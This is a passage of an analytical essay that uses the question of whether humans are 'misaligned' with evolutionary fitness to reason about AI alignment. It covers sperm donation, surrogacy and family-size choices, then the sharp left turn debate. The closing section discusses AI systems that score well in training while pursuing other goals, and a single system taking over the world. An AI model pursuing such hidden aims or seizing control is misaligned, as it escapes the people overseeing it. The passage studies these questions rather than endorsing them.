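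Soares mentions another objection, that no small change to human psychology could greatly increase fitness, because selection would already have made that change. This is a good argument about the past, but sperm banks are too recent for selection to have adapted us to them. Today even a mild enthusiasm for donating might give a man several more children.

### Would a backlash rule out mass surrogacy?

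Tekofsky also objected to Ben Pace's suggestion that women who wanted to maximise their fitness would have dozens or thousands of children through surrogates. She expected society to turn on any woman who tried, and compared this with the hostility towards gene editing of human babies. The woman would need surrogates willing to face public condemnation and perhaps legal punishment, and her children might be shunned long after her death.

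If a backlash only made life harder for the children, it would have to be extremely severe to make surrogacy the worse choice. A woman with 50 children would have more grandchildren than a woman with two, unless the 50 had, on average, less than 4 per cent as many children each as the two did. Shunning would hardly reduce their fertility that much.

Preventing the births would be much more effective. Surrogates could refuse, clinics could turn the woman away, and courts could deny her parental rights, as a Los Angeles judge did with Xu Bo. Tekofsky's objection is therefore strongest against the largest numbers. Having thousands of children requires thousands of other people to cooperate, so the fact that nobody has done it is very weak evidence about what women want.

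The objection is weaker against options that attract little attention. In reply to Tekofsky's broader claim that some people do maximise fitness, Thomas Kwa pointed out that the average woman who wants successful children doesn't donate eggs or ask her male relatives to donate sperm. A brother who donates is unlikely to provoke public outrage, so the lack of interest in these options needs some other explanation.

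Tekofsky thought part of the explanation might be that some people care about the quality of their offspring as well as the number. She knows people, mostly women, who make all their major decisions with both in mind. They may have fewer children because they wait for a better partner or a higher income. Rob Bensinger asked whether richer and happier children actually have more children themselves. If they don't, a real maximiser might do better by having many poor children with few choices in life, and it would be strange for such a person to find that idea revolting.

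The evidence from Uppsala favours Bensinger, since people there who had small families had richer descendants but fewer of them. Tekofsky answered that parents who overestimate the benefits of quality are still optimisers, though bad ones. That is possible, so a gap can result from a mistake. Telling parents about the mistake would test this. Those who wanted descendants above all would start having more children, while those who wanted their children to have good lives would carry on as before, as most parents probably would.

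Another commenter accepted that people like Tekofsky's acquaintances exist, and that selection might make them more common over many generations. But the commenter argued that they are a small minority now, so humans in general are not fitness maximisers.

### One person or everyone

The formula assumes that one person changes their behaviour while everyone else carries on as before. This matters because most of the largest opportunities would vanish if many people took them. *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* makes this point in response to a commenter who criticised men for not donating sperm. If everyone constantly did all they could to spread their genes, humanity might not survive, although a few more people could do so without harm.

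When we estimate how many children a population could have, we should ask whether everyone could do the same thing, but to judge one man's aims we need to know what he could gain while others behave as they actually do. His decision to donate sperm has almost no effect on humanity's survival but a large effect on how many children he has. A commenter on Soares's post defended restraint, arguing that evading donation limits is a form of cheating and that people who want their genes to last should help their whole group survive. That may be good ethics, but selection within a group still favours those who don't hold back, which is why the imaginary gene A spreads and gene B disappears.

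A population of perfect maximisers would look very different from ours, although its members might not have many more surviving children. Suppose that every man cared only about his number of descendants. As long as sperm banks had room for more donors, men would rush to apply and would bid against one another for places. A man willing to spend $200,000 on raising his own child should be willing to pay up to about that much to father a child whom someone else will raise. Men would keep applying until another application was no longer worth its cost. The average donor would then have very few children, but no man would have an easy way left to have more.

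Many sperm banks pay their donors, yet several countries still have too few donors, even though men have been able to donate for decades. This shortage is better evidence about people's aims than the average number of children, because crowding, disease or hunger can hold that average at two even when people want more.

### From outcomes to aims

Even so, neither a large gap nor a small one reliably shows whether an organism aims to maximize its reproduction. A large gap can come from constraint, as with infertile couples or elephant seals that die young, or from error, as with parents who mistakenly expect that having fewer children will leave them more descendants.

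A small gap is no more reliable as a sign that an animal wants offspring. Toystory, a bull with an estimated 500,000 offspring, came about as close to the maximum for his species as any animal ever has, and he did not know he had any calves. Hutterite women averaged about ten births because their religion forbade birth control, and a woman who followed that rule out of obedience would have had as many children as one who wanted a huge family. Before modern contraception, a man could have many children simply because he liked sex.

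A shortfall is stronger evidence about what a man wants if he could easily have done better. Suppose that 80 per cent of men who cared only about having descendants would try to donate sperm at some point in their lives, compared with 1 per cent of other men. If both kinds of men were equally common, a man who never tried would be about five times as likely to be one of the others as to be one who cared only about having descendants. Failing to have a thousand children would hardly change the odds, because nearly every man fails to do so whatever he wants.

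On the earlier estimate, applying to a sperm bank is worth only 0.16 of a child, which is an 8 per cent increase in fitness for a man who would otherwise have two children. The commenter who criticised non-donors in *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* exaggerated the benefit by claiming that men are passing up increases of more than 10,000 per cent for the price of a monthly subway pass. A man with two children would need 200 more for an increase of that size, and very few donors have so many.

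But 8 per cent is still a large advantage by the standards of natural selection. The same commenter notes that the genetic variants that let adults digest milk, which spread unusually fast, had an advantage of about 5 per cent. Applying to a sperm bank is also only one of several easy steps a man could take. TekhneMakre asked how many men have had their sperm tested. A man who longed for descendants would probably want to know the result, especially since he could donate privately if the banks turned him down.

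Martin Randall looked up sperm banks' acceptance rates and concluded that men's lack of interest is evidence against the idea that they maximise fitness, but less decisive evidence than it first appears. TekhneMakre agreed that he made good points but still found the evidence overwhelming. Randall's caution is right about any one man, who may have heard that most applicants fail or may have a partner who objects. But such reasons don't explain as easily why so few men take any of these steps.

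All this shows that most people have aims besides leaving descendants, but not that they are indifferent to having them. According to the same post, couples stop using contraception because they want a family, and some go through IVF. An instinct for sex alone would not lead people to seek fertility treatment. One commenter replied that wanting children is another stand-in for fitness, like wanting sex. People often put enormous effort into one or two children when having fifteen, of whom eight survived, would have left more descendants.

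*The Evolution Argument Sucks* disputes the claim that most people care about love, family and children, and perhaps about passing on some of their traits, but not about genes as such. It argues that passing on traits is the same as spreading one's genes, so humans are at least partly aligned. In ordinary life, the two do go together. To separate them, Soares asks whether parents would feel that they had lost nearly everything of value if their children swapped their biological bodies for silicon ones. He expects that the parents would still love their children. Many people also love adopted children as their own, which suggests that genes are not what they mainly care about, although others choose IVF partly because they want a genetic child.

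Cannell believes that some people strongly pursue their own fitness, such as men who go to great lengths, or even commit crimes, to donate sperm for little or no money. TekhneMakre accepts that prolific donors and women who freely choose to have a dozen children mostly count as examples, but thinks there are very few of them. When Cannell also mentioned Elon Musk, who has many children, TekhneMakre asked how many sperm donations Musk could make if he really tried. It is right to compare the number of children a person has with the number he could have had, since a billionaire with ten children may fall further short of his maximum than a poor man with none.

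### Does only the outcome count?

Cannell rejects this approach. He thinks it makes no difference to selection whether someone leaves no children because they died young or because they chose not to have any. He treats the two as failures of different parts of the body.

Cannell's positive argument concerns humanity as a whole. For about 10,000 years, people have reshaped the world to suit their own aims rather than to spread their genes. If those aims had conflicted badly with fitness, the human population should have shrunk. It grew enormously, so he concludes that any misalignment had only a small effect.

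He is right that motives make no difference to selection, because a gene variant becomes rarer whenever its carriers leave fewer descendants, for whatever reason. But these writers use "misalignment" to talk about aims, and the reason someone has no children can be excellent evidence of their aims.

Population growth doesn't limit the size of the gap either. A fund manager can make clients rich in a rising market while choosing every investment for its commission. To find out whether he is working for them, we would need to know what else he could have bought. TekhneMakre makes a similar point about technology. People wanted food, safety and medicine for their own sake, and these also kept more children alive, so we can infer little from that about whether people wanted more descendants. To find out, TekhneMakre suggests looking at what people do once they no longer have to worry about survival,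 and people in rich countries have mostly chosen small families.

Cannell's evidence from extinction is weaker than it looks. He argues that if intelligence often made species stop reproducing, archaeologists should have found the ruins of earlier dinosaur or elephant civilisations. He concedes that any species able to ask the question must have survived so far, so our own survival is only weak evidence. A commenter on his post offered three explanations for the missing ruins: misalignment may be rare, intelligent species may often become misaligned but hardly ever evolve, or they may usually move beyond biology. The commenter suspected a combination of the last two. If intelligent species hardly ever evolve, we would find no ruins even if they all died out.

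The two also disagreed about whether predictions count as evidence. TekhneMakre expects people to abandon DNA once they have the technology, while Cannell calls it circular to use a predicted failure as evidence of failure. Cannell is right that a prediction is not an observation, but at least some people already want to leave DNA behind, and that wish is direct evidence about their aims even if nobody ever fulfils it.

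By the end of the dialogue, TekhneMakre had stopped saying that humans are misaligned with evolution, reasoning that evolution has no plans or preferences about the future to be misaligned with. TekhneMakre instead used the term "selection-misalignment" for when a process selects strongly for one thing and produces an agent that pursues another. The definition of misalignment used here already describes this, so the new term doesn't change the argument.

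### What carries over to AI

Humans did well if the baseline is ancestral conditions. They left descendants for hundreds of thousands of years without aiming to have as many as possible. An AI system might likewise score highly throughout its training while pursuing something that only correlates with a high score in those conditions. Developers therefore can't infer a system's aims from its training results.

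A single example is enough to establish this much, and hardly anyone in the debate disputes it. In a comment on Cannell's post, Byrnes separated several claims that people tend to conflate. He wrote that a trained system will not necessarily want what its training rewarded, though it may, and that its chance of failing catastrophically depends on how it learns. For the methods he expected developers to use for human-level AI, he guessed that chance was about 50 per cent, a figure he didn't base on evolution. Cannell objected even to the first claim. He thought that an ancient Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin did want fitness, in any reasonable sense of the word.

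Soares, Yudkowsky and TekhneMakre worry about new options. Once people could use contraception, their drives led to fewer children, and an AI system that invents new technology will also face choices that never came up in training. Byrnes makes the same point with a story in which Ev designs every human drive herself, yet would have been astonished by video games, weight-loss drugs and birth control. He adds that we can't say whether she would be pleased, because she could have had many different goals and still have built the same humans. For example, if people replaced DNA with some other molecule, she might not mind or she might be horrified.

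Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that this is the wrong comparison. The "sharp left turn" is a sudden jump in a system's abilities after which it no longer behaves well. Developers worry about training a system in one environment and then using the same system in another. But modern people never lived in the ancestral environment and have learned in the modern one since birth, so Pope regards ancestral and modern humans as two separate training runs that started from similar genes. Different results from two runs with different data don't show how one trained system will behave when conditions change.

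This is a good point about people born recently, but some people lived through the change. Women who were already adults when the contraceptive pill came into use around 1960 had formed their values without it, and many took it. They more closely resemble a trained system that is given a new option. They could have had fewer children without any change in their aims.

Pope's stronger objection is that evolution and AI training work differently. Evolution adjusts genes once a generation. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion over 20 years, with no correction from evolution if the person is learning the wrong values. To recreate this situation, developers would have to build a learner whose rewards did not include the developers' goals, give it billions of times more optimisation than the process that built it, and leave it unsupervised. Pope thinks no sensible developer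 would do so. Ordinary AI training adjusts the network that does the thinking, so it can shape a system's values much more directly than selection could shape human values.

Payor doubted that the difference is so large, because training changes whatever improves the score, and a network has no separate part labelled "values" for it to adjust. Training could therefore produce a similar tangle of drives to the one evolution produced. Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, which is why he replaced it with a designer. He also accepts that supervision could make a big difference, since Ev left humans alone for 100,000 years, whereas developers can check their systems constantly. But he doubts that testing in advance can give much confidence about a system that keeps learning, because it will keep having ideas that nobody thought to test.

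Distance from a perfect optimiser is the least useful baseline. As Cannell emphasises, every trained system will fall short of perfection, so it isn't alarming that humans do too. Soares answers that small differences in aims become large when a powerful system pushes them to extremes. Alex Turner, commenting as TurnTrout, thought this proved too much. He imagined a copy of himself that differed only in valuing coffee at $40 a month, and asked whether the two would become seriously misaligned as soon as they gained enough power. That seems unlikely. How much a difference in aims matters depends on what it is about, and we can't learn that from how many children short of the maximum a person is.

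Cannell also expects a large population of AI systems to serve human goals reasonably well even if most individual systems don't, just as humanity multiplied although many people had no children. He admits that this fails if one system suddenly takes over the world. He compares that to one medieval person gaining powerful magic, and gives only a 50 to 90 per cent chance that the resulting world would still do reasonably well by the standard of genetic fitness.

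Developers ultimately care about outcomes, as Cannell says they should, but they have to decide whether to release a system before they know what it will do with options it has never had. A good record so far helps somewhat with that decision, but knowing the system's goals would help much more.
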